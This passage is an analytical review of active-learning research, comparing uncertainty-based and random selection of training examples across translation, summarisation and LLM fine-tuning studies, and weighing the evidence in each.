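One experiment suggests that confident errors can make good training data. In *Reconstructing Biological Pathways by Applying Selective Incremental Learning*, Saha, Dhar and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to predict whether one protein increases or decreases the activity or amount of another. They started with 20 of 517 known relationships as training examples and compared two ways of adding up to four more in each of 25 rounds. The mixed method added the examples the model got wrong with the lowest entropy, which are its most confident errors, and those it got right with the highest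 entropy. The other method added only the most confident errors.

Training on confident errors alone gave an average accuracy of 93.0%, compared with 75.7% for the mixed method (p = 0.03). It also used fewer added examples, 84 on average instead of 93. Each method had only three trials, but the lowest accuracy with confident errors alone (90%) was above the highest with the mixed method (83%).

The researchers suggest that some of the false confidence came from proteins that appear very often in the data. One of them, TNF, regulates 177 others. The model may have been confident about any relationship involving TNF, even when the second protein was rare and the prediction was wrong. Adding confident errors brought in 24 of these rare proteins, compared with 16 that were unique to the mixed method.

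The experiment is not a direct test of uncertainty sampling. The model had already got all the uncertain examples right, whereas an ordinary batch of them would include many errors. The experiment also included no comparison with random selection. The method can't be used on an unlabelled pool, because Saha and colleagues needed the true labels to know which confident predictions were wrong.

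## Training translation and summarisation models on uncertain examples

Uncertainty sampling also assumes that labelling uncertain examples improves a model more than labelling random ones. Early experiments in translation and summarisation tested this by training models on each kind of example. In translation, choosing examples by uncertainty usually worked better than choosing them at random, though often only slightly. In summarisation, a 2021 study reported a small gain, but a larger study soon afterwards found none.

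### Choosing sentences to translate

Zhao and colleagues used three collections of existing translations into English: four million sentence pairs from German, four million from Russian and 800,000 from Lithuanian. The existing translations stood in for the work of a human translator. Their model was a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with no earlier training. In each of twelve rounds they added 1.67% of the collection, measured in words, to the training data, so the final model was trained on 20% of it. The first batch alone contained roughly 67,000 German sentences.

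Most acquisition functions beat random selection in all three languages. Choosing the longest or the shortest sentences gave worse results than random selection. Total token entropy favours long sentences. The German sentences it chose averaged 47 words, compared with 25 for random selection, so the same budget covered only about half as many.

Zhao and colleagues also designed a score that doesn't use the model at all. They called it delfy, short for decay logarithm frequency. It favours sentences whose words are common in the untranslated pool but rare in the sentences chosen so far. Each word w has a weight

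F(w) = log(count of w in the pool + 1) / sum of the same logarithm over all words in the pool

and the score of a sentence is the average of its discounted word weights:

delfy = mean of F(w) × e^(−a) × e^(−b)

Here a is the number of times the word appears in the sentences already translated. The sentences are first ranked using only the discount based on a, and b is the number of times the word appears in the sentences ranked above the current one. The discount based on b keeps a batch from filling up with similar sentences. Under either discount, a word that has appeared once keeps 37% of its weight, and one that has appeared three times keeps 5%. Common words such as "the" therefore add almost nothing, and the score depends mainly on words that are new to the training set.

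delfy beat the best uncertainty score. A combination did better still: it ranked the sentences by delfy and by an uncertainty score, usually mean token entropy, and chose those with the lowest sum of ranks. In the last round it was ahead of the best uncertainty score by 1.4 BLEU points for German, 1.6 for Russian and 1.1 for Lithuanian.

The uncertainty scores may also work partly because they select sentences with a wider vocabulary. The randomly chosen German sentences contained 33% of the distinct words in the collection, those chosen by mean token entropy 52%, and those chosen by delfy 94%. A model tends to be uncertain about sentences with words it has not learned, so choosing uncertain sentences indirectly selects new words.

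### Choosing the most certain sentences instead

Zhao and colleagues tested whether difficult sentences were the right ones to label by instead selecting the sentences each score ranked lowest. They did this for translation from English to Lithuanian, again with 20% of the collection. Random selection reached a BLEU score of 18.5.

| Score | Highest-ranked sentences | Lowest-ranked sentences |
|---|---|---|
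| Least-confident | 17.5 | 16.0 |
| Margin | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| Mean token entropy | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| Total token entropy | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| delfy | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Combination | 19.8 | 16.0 |

The most certain sentences made much worse training data than the most uncertain ones, so the scores do help identify useful sentences. But random selection did nearly as well as the best of the four uncertainty scores and better than two of them. A random sample already contains plenty of difficult sentences, and avoiding the easy ones brought little further benefit.

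### Gains from back-translation

According to the paper, a model trained on human translations of 20% of the collection can beat one trained on all of it. That result also depends on back-translation, a way of making extra training data without paying a translator. To train a German-to-English model, for example, the researchers use an English-to-German model to translate real English sentences into German, then add the resulting pairs to the training set.

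For these experiments, Zhao and colleagues started with a random 10% of each collection and added 1% in each of ten rounds. They used the acquisition function to choose both the sentences for the human translator and the sentences the models would translate for each other. The table gives the final BLEU scores.

| Direction | Whole collection, no back-translation | Random selection | Best uncertainty score | Combination | Combination with extra synthetic data |
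|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 32.5 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| English to German | 27.3 | 23.6 | 25.5 | 26.9 | 27.4 |
| Russian to English | 33.9 | 28.4 | 32.1 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| English to Russian | 36.6 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 37.4 |
| Lithuanian to English | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.0 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| English to Lithuanian | 20.3 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 21.3 |

Only the results in the last column are better than those for the whole collection in every translation direction. For these results, models from the last three rounds also translated the selected sentences again, giving each sentence several translations. This step and the reuse of earlier synthetic data added between 0.5 and 1.6 points without changing which sentences the human translator received. The researchers didn't try this with randomly selected sentences, so the gain isn't evidence for the value of choosing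 sentences well.

The gap between random selection and the other methods is also hard to interpret, because it reflects the choice of synthetic data as well as the choice of examples to label. For English to Lithuanian, the combination beat random selection by 4.6 points here but by 1.3 in the experiment with reversed scores, which apparently used no back-translation. Random selection scored 15.7 here and 18.5 there. Much of the larger gap may therefore come from avoiding bad synthetic data. Zhao and colleagues found that back-translating everything in the pool made their models worse, and they argue that synthetic pairs need more careful selection than real ones.

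### The same question in English and Spanish

Zeng, Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Evaluation of Active Learning Techniques for Neural MT*, had already compared a wider range of methods on one language pair, English–Spanish. They trained a Transformer on 200,000 random sentence pairs, then added 100,000 sentences at a time from a pool of about one million. The table gives BLEU averaged over the rounds.

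| Method | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Attention to source words | 29.35 |
| Random selection | 29.54 |
| Entropy over the five best translations | 29.93 |
| Negative mean log-probability | 30.06 |
| Dissimilarity to labelled sentences | 30.17 |
| Common but new word sequences | 30.22 |
| Round-trip likelihood | 30.29 |

Negative mean log-probability, which ranks sentences in the same order as NSP, beat random selection by about half a point on average. This average understates the differences in the early rounds, because the researchers continued until the pool was empty, so every method ended with the same training data. As in the other translation study, a method based on word counts did slightly better than selecting by the model's confidence in its own output.

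Round-trip likelihood uses two models. One translates the English sentence into Spanish, and the other computes how probable the original English is, given that Spanish:

round-trip score = −log p(source | translation) / source length

A high score suggests that the translation has lost part of the meaning, so the method can reveal some confident errors that NSP would miss. If the first model confidently leaves out a clause, the second is unlikely to predict that clause. The method would still miss a mistake that both models learned from the same data.

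Only one method did worse than random selection. It selected sentences with source words that had received little attention from the model, and these tended to be very long sentences with many rare words. Zeng and colleagues attribute its failure to the Transformer's many layers of attention, which don't match source words to translated words as directly as the attention in older networks did.

### Bayesian Active Summarization

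Gidiotis and Tsoumakas applied BLEUVar to abstractive summarisation, in which the model writes a summary in its own words. They used PEGASUS, a network pretrained extensively for summarisation, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They first trained the model on 50 random articles, then ran 75 rounds, labelling ten examples in each.

Generating ten summaries for every article in a pool of 200,000 would have taken too long, so in each round the researchers drew 100 or 200 articles at random, computed BLEUVar for those, and labelled the ten with the highest scores. They skipped any article with a BLEUVar above 0.96, a cut-off they chose after some experimentation, because extreme uncertainty can mean that a document is malformed, in another language or empty of content.

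The table gives the best ROUGE-1 score within each budget, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation. ROUGE-1 measures the quality of a generated summary by its word overlap with the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Selection method | Up to 150 training labels | Up to 800 training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 42.06 ± 0.34 | 43.25 ± 0.32 |
| BLEUVar, 100 articles scored per round | 42.39 ± 0.42 | 43.40 ± 0.28 |
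| BLEUVar, 200 articles scored per round | 42.55 ± 0.28 | 43.38 ± 0.24 |

The largest gain was half a point with 150 labels, and it had almost disappeared by 800. With three runs per method, a difference that small could easily be chance. The paper emphasises that BLEUVar reached about 95% of the score of a model trained on the full dataset, but random selection reached about 94%. Every method also used 100 additional labelled articles to decide when to stop training, so the 150-label runs used 250 labels in total.

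### Summaries chosen by uncertainty

Tsvigun and colleagues tested five uncertainty scores on a wider range of texts. Their datasets were emails with subject lines as summaries, how-to articles from WikiHow, and medical papers from PubMed with their abstracts as summaries. The reference summaries averaged about 8, 77 and 264 tokens, respectively. Tsvigun and colleagues trained BART, another pretrained network, on all three datasets and PEGASUS on the emails. They added ten documents in each round and repeated every experiment nine times with different random seeds.

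None of the five scores beat random selection. NSP and ENSP, which averages NSP over dropout masks, did worst on the emails, and NSP came last with both networks. The results on the other two datasets were similar. On the emails, training on the examples selected using NSP also produced the summaries least consistent with their source documents.

The emails came from Enron, an American energy company, and the examples printed in the paper suggest that the methods went wrong by selecting emails that were poor examples for learning to write subject lines. NSP selected a daily horoscope with the subject line "These things are beginning to scare me". It also selected a table of pipeline volumes, a word-of-the-day message about "tantivy", and a list of identification codes whose subject was the file name "Book2.xls". A model can't learn to derive that file name from the message, because the message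 doesn't contain the necessary information. SacreBLEUVar selected an email about going to a jazz festival that had the subject "southwest.com weekly specials".

NSP did find inputs on which the model would do badly, but their labels had little bearing on other emails.

NSP also selected multiple examples with the same summary. The table gives the average share of a batch's summaries that fully or largely duplicated another in the same batch.

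| Selection method | Complete duplicates, first round | Complete duplicates, all rounds | Partial duplicates, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSP | 33.3% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| ENSP | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| SacreBLEUVar | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Random selection | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Identical or nearly identical emails get nearly identical scores, so they are selected in the same batch. With NSP, about 13 of 150 labels were wasted on such duplicates. In a later experiment with BART on the same emails, random selection gained 1.9 ROUGE-1 points between 100 and 150 labels. At that rate, losing 13 labels would lower the score by about half a point, so duplicates can explain part of a shortfall but probably not a large one.

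### In-domain diversity sampling

Tsvigun and colleagues proposed in-domain diversity sampling (IDDS) as an alternative. It chooses documents that are typical of the pool but unlike those already labelled, without using the summarisation model's uncertainty:

IDDS = λ × average similarity to the unlabelled pool − (1 − λ) × average similarity to the labelled documents

The similarity of two documents is the dot product of their embeddings. The researchers further trained BERT on the unlabelled documents so that it could distinguish texts from the same field, then used it to compute the embeddings. They set λ to 0.67, which gives twice as much weight to being typical as to being new. The table uses invented similarities for three emails.

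| Email | Similarity to pool | Similarity to labelled emails | IDDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business request like many already labelled | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Business request on a new subject | 0.7 | 0.2 | **0.40** |
| Horoscope | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The annotator would get the request on a new subject. The horoscope is even less like the labelled emails, but it ranks last because its similarity to the pool is low. The score doesn't need summaries from the model, so a researcher can choose all the documents before training starts.

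IDDS beat random selection on all three datasets. The table gives the percentage change in ROUGE-1 relative to random selection.

| Dataset and network | Initial batch | Round 5 | Round 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, BART | +48.8% | +11.2% | +4.1% | +10.2% |
| Emails, PEGASUS | −24.8% | +6.9% | +4.8% | +7.6% |
| WikiHow, BART | +6.3% | +1.9% | +2.6% | +2.3% |
| PubMed, BART | +8.0% | +12.0% | +9.5% | +8.9% |

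The paper also reports an improvement of up to 58% on the emails, but that figure combines IDDS with self-learning, in which the model trains on its own summaries of unlabelled documents. Self-learning is a separate source of improvement, like the extra synthetic data in the translation experiments. It also helped on the emails when examples were chosen at random, but it reduced quality on WikiHow, where the summaries are longer.

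### Why the two summarisation studies disagreed

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas tested only BLEUVar, whereas Tsvigun and colleagues got their worst results with NSP and ENSP. The studies differ on whether BLEUVar is slightly better than random selection or no better, but they also used it quite differently.

| | Gidiotis and Tsoumakas | Tsvigun and colleagues |
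|---|---|---|
| Texts | News | Emails, how-to articles, medical papers |
| Main network | PEGASUS | BART |
| Documents scored per round | 100 or 200 | About 14,400 emails, 10,000 articles or 1,000 papers |
| Share of scored documents labelled | 10% or 5% | 0.07%, 0.1% or 1% |
| Cut-off for extreme uncertainty | 0.96 | None |
| Runs | 3 | 9 |

Labelling the top ten of 200 random articles is a mild form of uncertainty sampling. The random sample usually misses the strangest documents in the pool because they are rare, and the cut-off removes most of those that are sampled. Near-duplicates are also unlikely to appear together in a random 200. Taking the top ten of 14,400 emails, however, selects the horoscopes. These differences could explain why BLEUVar did no harm in the earlier study, and perhaps why it helped.

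Later experiments make a simpler explanation more likely, which is that the half-point advantage reported in 2021 may just have been luck. In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, Ioannou, Passali and colleagues (2026) tested PEGASUS on XSum again, with five runs and a budget of 150 labels. Random selection scored 43.4 and BLEUVar 43.3. They used the original code, and Tsoumakas is a co-author of both papers, so differences in implementation are unlikely to explain the missing gain.

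*DUAL* (Giouroukis, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas, 2025) compared BLEUVar and IDDS with random selection on four datasets, using BART, PEGASUS and FLAN-T5 Large with six runs each. Both papers introduce a new selection method, but their baseline results are useful here. The table summarises ROUGE-1 at 150 labels.

| | Giouroukis and colleagues, 12 comparisons | Ioannou and colleagues, 6 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
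| BLEUVar above random selection | 5 | 1 |
| Average difference, BLEUVar | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| IDDS above random selection | 7 | 2 |
| Average difference, IDDS | −0.06 | +0.10 |

On average, neither method was better than random selection. IDDS did well early on in some cases. With PEGASUS on WikiHow, it led by 2.6 points after 50 labels but by only 0.3 after 150. With BART on the same dataset, it fell behind random selection, whereas Tsvigun and colleagues had found a gain of 2.6% at that stage. Giouroukis and colleagues trained the embeddings differently, so the two tests of IDDS are not identical. Even so, a method that depends on such details is risky for a project that can buy labels only once.

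With a larger budget, BLEUVar clearly beat random selection in one case. Ioannou and colleagues measured how many labels each method needed to reach 90% of the quality obtained with the full dataset. For BART on the emails, BLEUVar needed 1,300 labels and random selection needed 2,000. But BLEUVar needed more labels than random selection for BART on XSum (1,700 against 1,600) and for PEGASUS on the emails (2,000 against 1,800).

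### Does uncertainty pick out noise?

Tsvigun and colleagues suggest that uncertainty had worked in translation but not in summarisation because translation is easier to learn, which makes a model's uncertainty more reliable. A translation is usually about as long as its source, and acceptable translations vary less than acceptable summaries. In summarisation, they argue, selecting by uncertainty often picks noisy documents that are useless or harmful for training.

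The translation studies they cite only weakly support this contrast. All three date from 2013 or earlier, before the Transformer, and in one of them, the 2009 study by Haffari and colleagues, choosing sentences by confidence worked poorly. Zeng and colleagues provide a better comparison. Their confidence score ranks inputs in the same order as NSP, yet it beat random selection in translation, while NSP did worst in summarisation.

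Some evidence also supports the claim about reliability. Log-probability predicted translation quality at least weakly in every language pair that Fomicheva and colleagues tested, whereas perplexity was worse than guessing at finding errors in text that chat models wrote from a source. These results come from different models and use different definitions of quality, so they are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

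There is more direct evidence that unusual documents harm training. When Tsvigun and colleagues set λ to zero, IDDS stopped comparing documents with the pool and chose only those unlike the ones already labelled, so it picked many outliers. After 15 rounds, BART's ROUGE-1 on the emails was 23.7, compared with 28.7 at λ = 0.67. This was also well below random selection, which scored about 27.6, judging by the reported percentage gain.

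It is less clear whether uncertainty scores choose more of these documents than random selection does. The paper shows a handful of examples but doesn't count noisy ones. Giouroukis and colleagues measured how far each selected document lay from its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. BLEUVar and random selection both chose documents with high outlier scores, which the researchers consider a likely reason for poor results. But if random selection picks as many outliers as BLEUVar does, outliers can't explain why BLEUVar fails to beat it.

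This measure covers only one kind of noise. Distance between documents wouldn't reveal that an ordinary email, like the one about the jazz festival, has a useless subject line, because the problem is in the label. The measurement also doesn't cover NSP, whose selections were the strangest in the examples.

If noise is the problem, BLEUVar should do worse on messy data than on carefully edited text. Across the two sets of later experiments, it scored an average of 0.50 points below random selection on the emails (five comparisons) and 0.11 points below on news and legislation (seven comparisons). Noise could explain the losses on the emails, but it doesn't explain why BLEUVar brought no gain on cleaner text. The email losses may also be due to BLEU being unreliable on short subject lines.

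The difference from translation could also have causes unrelated to the variety of summaries. The translation models were trained from scratch on tens or hundreds of thousands of sentences, so they benefited from new vocabulary. BART and PEGASUS had already been trained on English text and only had to learn a style of summary from about 150 examples. Three copies of one email in a batch of ten also do more harm than a few duplicates among 67,000 sentences.

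Zhao and colleagues repeated their translation experiment with the same task and data, this time starting from a model already trained on four million French–English pairs. All the uncertainty scores except total token entropy still beat random selection, but the gains were smaller than for a model trained from scratch. Some of the advantage in translation therefore seems to depend on how much the model has left to learn.

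## Training instruction-tuned and large language models on uncertain examples

An instruction-tuned model has even less left to learn than a pretrained translation model, because its developers have already trained it on many different tasks. Perlitz and colleagues tested active learning with one such model, FLAN-T5 Large, on nine datasets outside its training data.

| Task | Datasets | Quality measure |
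|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | MSCOCO, Parabank 1.0, Parabank 2.0 | iBLEU |
| Summarising | DebateSum, Reddit TL;DR | ROUGE-L |
| Writing a question for a given answer | NewsQA, MLQA | BLEU |
| Rewriting informal text formally | GYAFC, in two subject areas | G-Score |

The first three measures depend on word overlap with a reference. G-Score combines a classifier's rating of the text's formality with the text's similarity in meaning to the reference.

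The researchers compared random selection with two uncertainty scores, mean token entropy and BLEUVar with dropout. They also tested IDDS and Core-Set, which picks inputs as far as possible from those already labelled. They ran each method five times on each dataset, with up to 1,000 labels.

None of the methods consistently beat random selection. BLEUVar did well on the Reddit posts, but it had a significant advantage on at most one of the nine datasets. No method clearly helped with paraphrasing or formal rewriting, and the results for summaries and questions were mixed.

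To test for significance, the researchers paired each result with that of random selection from the same round and repetition, which gave 90 pairs per dataset from 18 rounds and five repetitions. They then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but rounds in the same repetition are not, because a lucky first batch stays in the training set for all 18. There were only five separate trials, so even the few significant gains are less certain than they look.

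Most of the improvement from training came in the first few rounds, sometimes after the first 20 labels. FLAN-T5 apparently needed only a few examples to learn what each task required, which left little for a selection method to improve.

### The quality of outputs in uncertain batches

The study also tested the two assumptions behind uncertainty sampling separately. For the first, the untrained FLAN-T5 generated an output for every input in the pool, and each method chose a batch of 100. The researchers compared the average quality of the outputs in each batch with that of the whole pool. BLEUVar chose inputs with worse outputs than average, as it should if the assumption holds. Mean token entropy tended to do the same, but less consistently across datasets.

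The scores therefore identified weak outputs, but training on those examples brought no reliable gain. In summarisation, Tsvigun and colleagues had blamed noisy documents, and their NSP batches also contained many duplicates. Perlitz and colleagues checked the batches of 100 for both problems. To detect outliers, they measured how far each input lay from its ten nearest neighbours in the pool. To detect near-duplicates, they measured how widely each batch was spread around its centre. The uncertain batches were close to random ones on both measures.

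This makes it hard to blame unusual inputs for the poor results, though bad reference outputs could still be responsible.

### The Oracle experiment

To test the second assumption, Perlitz and colleagues built a selection method called Oracle, which would be impossible in a real project. (In other papers, "oracle" often means the annotator.) It worked in three steps:

1. Generate an output for every input in the pool.
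2. Score each output against the hidden reference, using the quality measure for the task.
3. Label the inputs with the lowest scores.

If a model learned most from the examples it handled worst, Oracle should have beaten every other method. Instead, it generally did very poorly.

The Oracle result is the strongest evidence against treating error as a measure of training value. Oracle ranks the outputs by the same measure that the researchers use to judge the trained model, so its result can't be explained by a failure to find errors. When an ordinary uncertainty score fails to beat random selection, it may be bad at finding errors, and a better score might succeed. The Oracle result also suggests that improving an uncertainty score could lead to worse training results, because the more accurately a score predicts low quality on these measures, the more its choices will resemble Oracle's.

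However, a low score doesn't always mean a bad output. Suppose the model paraphrases "The meeting was postponed until Friday" as "They delayed the meeting to Friday", and the reference is "We'll gather at the end of the week instead". The paraphrase is good, but it shares almost no words with the reference, so Oracle would select the example. Oracle will also tend to select examples whose references are wrong. Software produced the Parabank paraphrases, and Reddit users summarised their own posts, so some of the references in these datasets are of uncertain quality. Oracle may therefore have done badly partly because it selected the worst references in the pool. A human annotator who wrote a new output for the same input might provide a much better training example.

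Oracle also chose only the examples with the worst outputs. Examples that the model gets partly right could be more useful, but the experiment didn't test them. The experiment used one model with one set of training settings, and the published curves for Oracle stop at 500 labels. With more labels, a model that had already learned the common cases might gain more from difficult ones.

The results may differ for tasks with a single correct answer. In the small protein experiment by Saha and colleagues, BERT learned well from its most confident errors. Each label was one of two possible relationships between proteins, so a wrong prediction could not be a good answer worded differently from the label.

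### STAR and low-rank fine-tuning

In *STAR*, Zhang and colleagues tested uncertainty sampling on three tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), yes/no questions (BoolQ) and multiple-choice questions (OpenBookQA). They trained Llama 2 7B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

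new weights = W + α × B × A

where α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this can reduce the number of trained values from 16.8 million to about 66,000 (at rank 8). B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged before training begins.

The researchers compared random selection with selection by total token entropy and by the negative log-probability of the reference answer. The last score can't be computed before labelling, but it provides a second test of the idea behind Oracle, because it favours examples where the model assigns a low probability to the correct answer.

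The table gives the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all rounds, in per cent.

| Selection method | GSM8K | BoolQ | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 27.37 | 60.46 | 63.44 |
| Total token entropy | 27.16 | 60.65 | 63.36 |
| Negative log-probability of the reference answer | 27.30 | 58.39 | 63.05 |
| Total token entropy, combined with the base model's | 27.68 | 61.01 | 64.51 |
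| The same, with regularised training | 28.83 | 61.91 | 66.17 |

Selecting examples by total token entropy did about as well as selecting them at random. Selecting them by the score that uses the reference answers did worse than random on all three datasets, by two points on BoolQ. Performance here was measured by accuracy, so mismatched wording can't explain the loss on BoolQ.

A more likely reason is that selecting errors can unbalance the training data. Suppose the model tends to answer "true". Most of the questions whose correct answers have the lowest probability will then be ones where the answer is "false". A batch of these could push the model towards answering "false", and the next batch could push it back. Zhang and colleagues found that results with this score varied a great deal on BoolQ, and suggest that the two-answer format may be responsible.

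They also looked into why total token entropy had failed. On OpenBookQA, uncertainty sampling did beat random selection when they trained all the model's weights, so LoRA seemed to be part of the problem. On BoolQ, they found that LoRA had made the model overconfident. The tuned model was right more often than the untuned one (73% compared with 45%), but it was also more confident when it was wrong. Its entropy after the first round had almost no correlation with the original model's entropy. However, they measured this only on the 1,000 examples with the highest entropy at the start, and restricting the range this way tends to lower a correlation.

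Their method, STAR, makes two changes. The first is to use a weighted average of the original model's entropy and the tuned model's entropy, with more weight on the tuned model in later rounds:

uncertainty = λ × (base model's entropy) + (1 − λ) × (tuned model's entropy)

where λ decreases from round to round. The second is to reduce overconfidence with two forms of regularisation, weight decay on B and dropout on A. When scoring the pool, they average the tuned model's entropy over several runs of Monte Carlo dropout.

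With both changes, total token entropy beat random selection by 1.5 to 2.7 points. But regularisation could make the model more accurate whichever examples it trained on, and the random baseline apparently did not include it. Combined entropy without regularisation is a fairer test because it changes only which examples are chosen. It beat random selection by 0.3 points on GSM8K, 0.6 on BoolQ and 1.1 on OpenBookQA.

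### Choosing instructions in a single step

Retraining a large model and rescoring the pool in every round takes a lot of computation. Bhatt and colleagues avoided this by scoring the examples with Llama 2 7B before fine-tuning it and choosing them all at once. They selected 20,000, 30,000 or 45,000 prompts from a pool of 99,000 in the FLAN V2 instruction collection, then fine-tuned the model on those prompts and their reference responses.

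Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same model and 90,000 prompts from the same collection. Two researchers worked on both papers. Both tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the difference in accuracy from random selection, in percentage points, averaged over the three budgets.

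| Score | MMLU, Bhatt and colleagues | BBH, Bhatt and colleagues | MMLU, Arabelly and colleagues | BBH, Arabelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | +0.15 | +0.21 | −1.23 | +0.10 |
| Product of token probabilities | −0.29 | +0.61 | −0.55 | +0.39 |
| Mean margin | −0.03 | −0.33 | −0.47 | +0.79 |
| Min margin | +0.08 | +0.60 | +0.15 | +1.00 |

Min margin, the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at any step, was the only score with a positive average in all four columns. It beat random selection in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the other three scores together did so in 15 of 36. Its gains were small, and each pair of MMLU and BBH results came from the same trained models, so the 12 comparisons amount to only six separate tests. In the second study's BBH results, random selection happened to do worse with 45,000 labels (38.1%) than with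 30,000 (40.0%), which made every other method look better than it should at the larger budget.

Any real advantage of min margin could come from its preference for long outputs, because longer responses provide more text to train on for each label. Neither study compared min margin with choosing the prompts that produced the longest outputs.

The figures for mean token entropy are also in doubt because Bhatt and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign and select the prompts with the highest values. Taken literally, this would select the prompts with the lowest entropy, on which the model is most certain. Arabelly and colleagues also describe the score as negative entropy. This may only be an error in the description, but if the code followed the formula, the first row of the table shows results for the opposite of uncertainty sampling.

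Bhatt and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare responses from models trained on 45,000 selected prompts with those from a model trained on 90,000 randomly chosen ones. The two margin scores did well in this test. Entropy and the product of token probabilities did about as well as random selection, or worse.

Their best results came from facility location, which ignores uncertainty and chooses prompts so that every prompt in the pool has a similar one in the selection. On MMLU it beat random selection by 0.8 to 2.2 points, but in the second study the difference ranged from −0.9 to +0.6 points.

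### Using confidence to divide labels among tasks

Arabelly and colleagues got better results by using uncertainty to decide how many labels each type of task should receive. Instruction datasets usually record where each prompt came from, and FLAN V2 covers 1,691 tasks, such as translating from French or classifying product reviews. The method, called weighted task diversity, first computes the model's average confidence on each task. The number of labels for the task is then

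labels = C / average confidence

where C is set so that the total matches the budget. Every task receives at least five labels if it has that many prompts. Within each task, the prompts are chosen at random.

The table shows accuracy on MMLU with different numbers of labels from FLAN V2.

| Selection method | 20,000 labels | 30,000 labels | 45,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 45.67 | 46.28 | 47.85 |
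| Equal numbers for each task | 45.83 | 46.25 | 48.63 |
| More for uncertain tasks | 47.88 | 48.34 | 48.46 |
| Only the most uncertain tasks | 47.50 | 47.56 | 47.66 |

At the two smaller budgets, dividing the labels equally among tasks was no better than random selection, while giving more labels to uncertain tasks added about two points, so the gain came mainly from the confidence weighting rather than from covering more tasks. At 45,000 labels, equal division did slightly better.

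Liu and colleagues' successful method for active testing used uncertainty in a similar way. Averaging over a group reduces the effect of quirks in individual outputs, such as unusual wording. Choosing examples at random within a task also makes the batch less likely to be full of near-duplicates or garbled prompts.

Confidence here is the product of the token probabilities, so it depends on the answer's length. Suppose a model translates sentences into 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, for a confidence of 0.12, and answers yes/no questions with a single token at 0.6. The translation task would receive five times as many labels, although the model is more certain of each translation token. Some of the gain could come from giving more labels to tasks with long answers.

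The method had a much larger advantage on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 prompts and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks. With 3,000 labels, it reached 39.7% on MMLU, compared with 33.3% for random selection and 35.3% for training on all 13,500 examples in the pool. Some of the data must therefore have been unhelpful or even harmful for MMLU, and the method may have done well by leaving much of it out. It also chose mostly question-answering and brainstorming examples, with few from classification or summarising, and MMLU tests question answering.

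### Choosing examples for a stronger model to imitate

The clearest success for an uncertainty score comes from Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*. They used the score to decide which examples a stronger "teacher" model should imitate when writing training data for a smaller "student". Each round had four steps:

1. The student answers every question in a seed dataset by greedy decoding.
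2. The researchers score each answer by its negative mean log-probability.
3. For each of the 1,000 questions with the highest scores, the teacher writes a new question based on it and works out the answer.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the student on all the teacher's examples so far.

The students were four models with seven or eight billion parameters, one for each dataset. Two datasets contained mathematics problems, one contained logic puzzles, and the fourth was the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The teacher was GPT-4o for the first three datasets and o3-mini for new Game of 24 questions.

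Depending on the dataset, random selection needed 1.3 to 2 times as many examples to match the best method. Uncertainty did best overall, ahead of methods in which a reward model or the teacher judged the student's answers, though the reward model worked slightly better on the logic puzzles. In a separate test on GSM8K, choosing the questions with the lowest uncertainty gave worse results than choosing those with the highest.

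The seed questions already had reference answers, so the researchers could also test scoring those answers instead of the student's own output. On GSM8K, this worked less well. The result agrees with those for *STAR*, where knowing how improbable the correct answer was also did not lead to better choices.

They also tried choosing questions that the student had answered incorrectly, which is close to what Oracle did. On GSM8K this did much worse than random selection. But it did as well as choosing by uncertainty on the other mathematics dataset and the Game of 24, and at least as well as any other method on the logic puzzles. So choosing errors does not fail on every task as it did with Oracle. Errors can lead to good training data when answers can be checked and the teacher writes a new example for each error.

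Kessler and colleagues avoided several problems that may have harmed uncertainty sampling in earlier experiments. Their questions have definite answers, so less of the uncertainty comes from the many ways to write a good response. The teacher writes a new answer, so an error in an old reference does not enter the training data. They also removed near-duplicates by discarding new questions that shared too many words with earlier ones, for all datasets except the Game of 24.

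Choosing questions by uncertainty seems to have worked by making the whole batch harder, since the teacher changed individual questions a great deal when rewriting them. A question's score correlated only weakly with the score of the new question based on it, but the median score of a batch was closely related to the median for the new questions. Uncertainty was also more informative about a group than about a single example when dividing labels among tasks.

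The result still conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that entropy gave no gain on GSM8K. They used real training examples, a base model without instruction tuning, and total entropy, which favours long outputs. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, but no experiment has tested them separately.

### Choosing pairs for preference tuning

Annotators can also compare two outputs instead of writing one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to favour the outputs they preferred. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random selection with a two-stage method at equal budgets. The method first finds prompts on which the model is uncertain, then filters the output pairs by the gap between their two reward scores. Random selection was a strong baseline. The paper notes that the current model's outputs already form a varied and relevant pool, which may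 leave active selection little to add.

### Choosing demonstrations for a prompt

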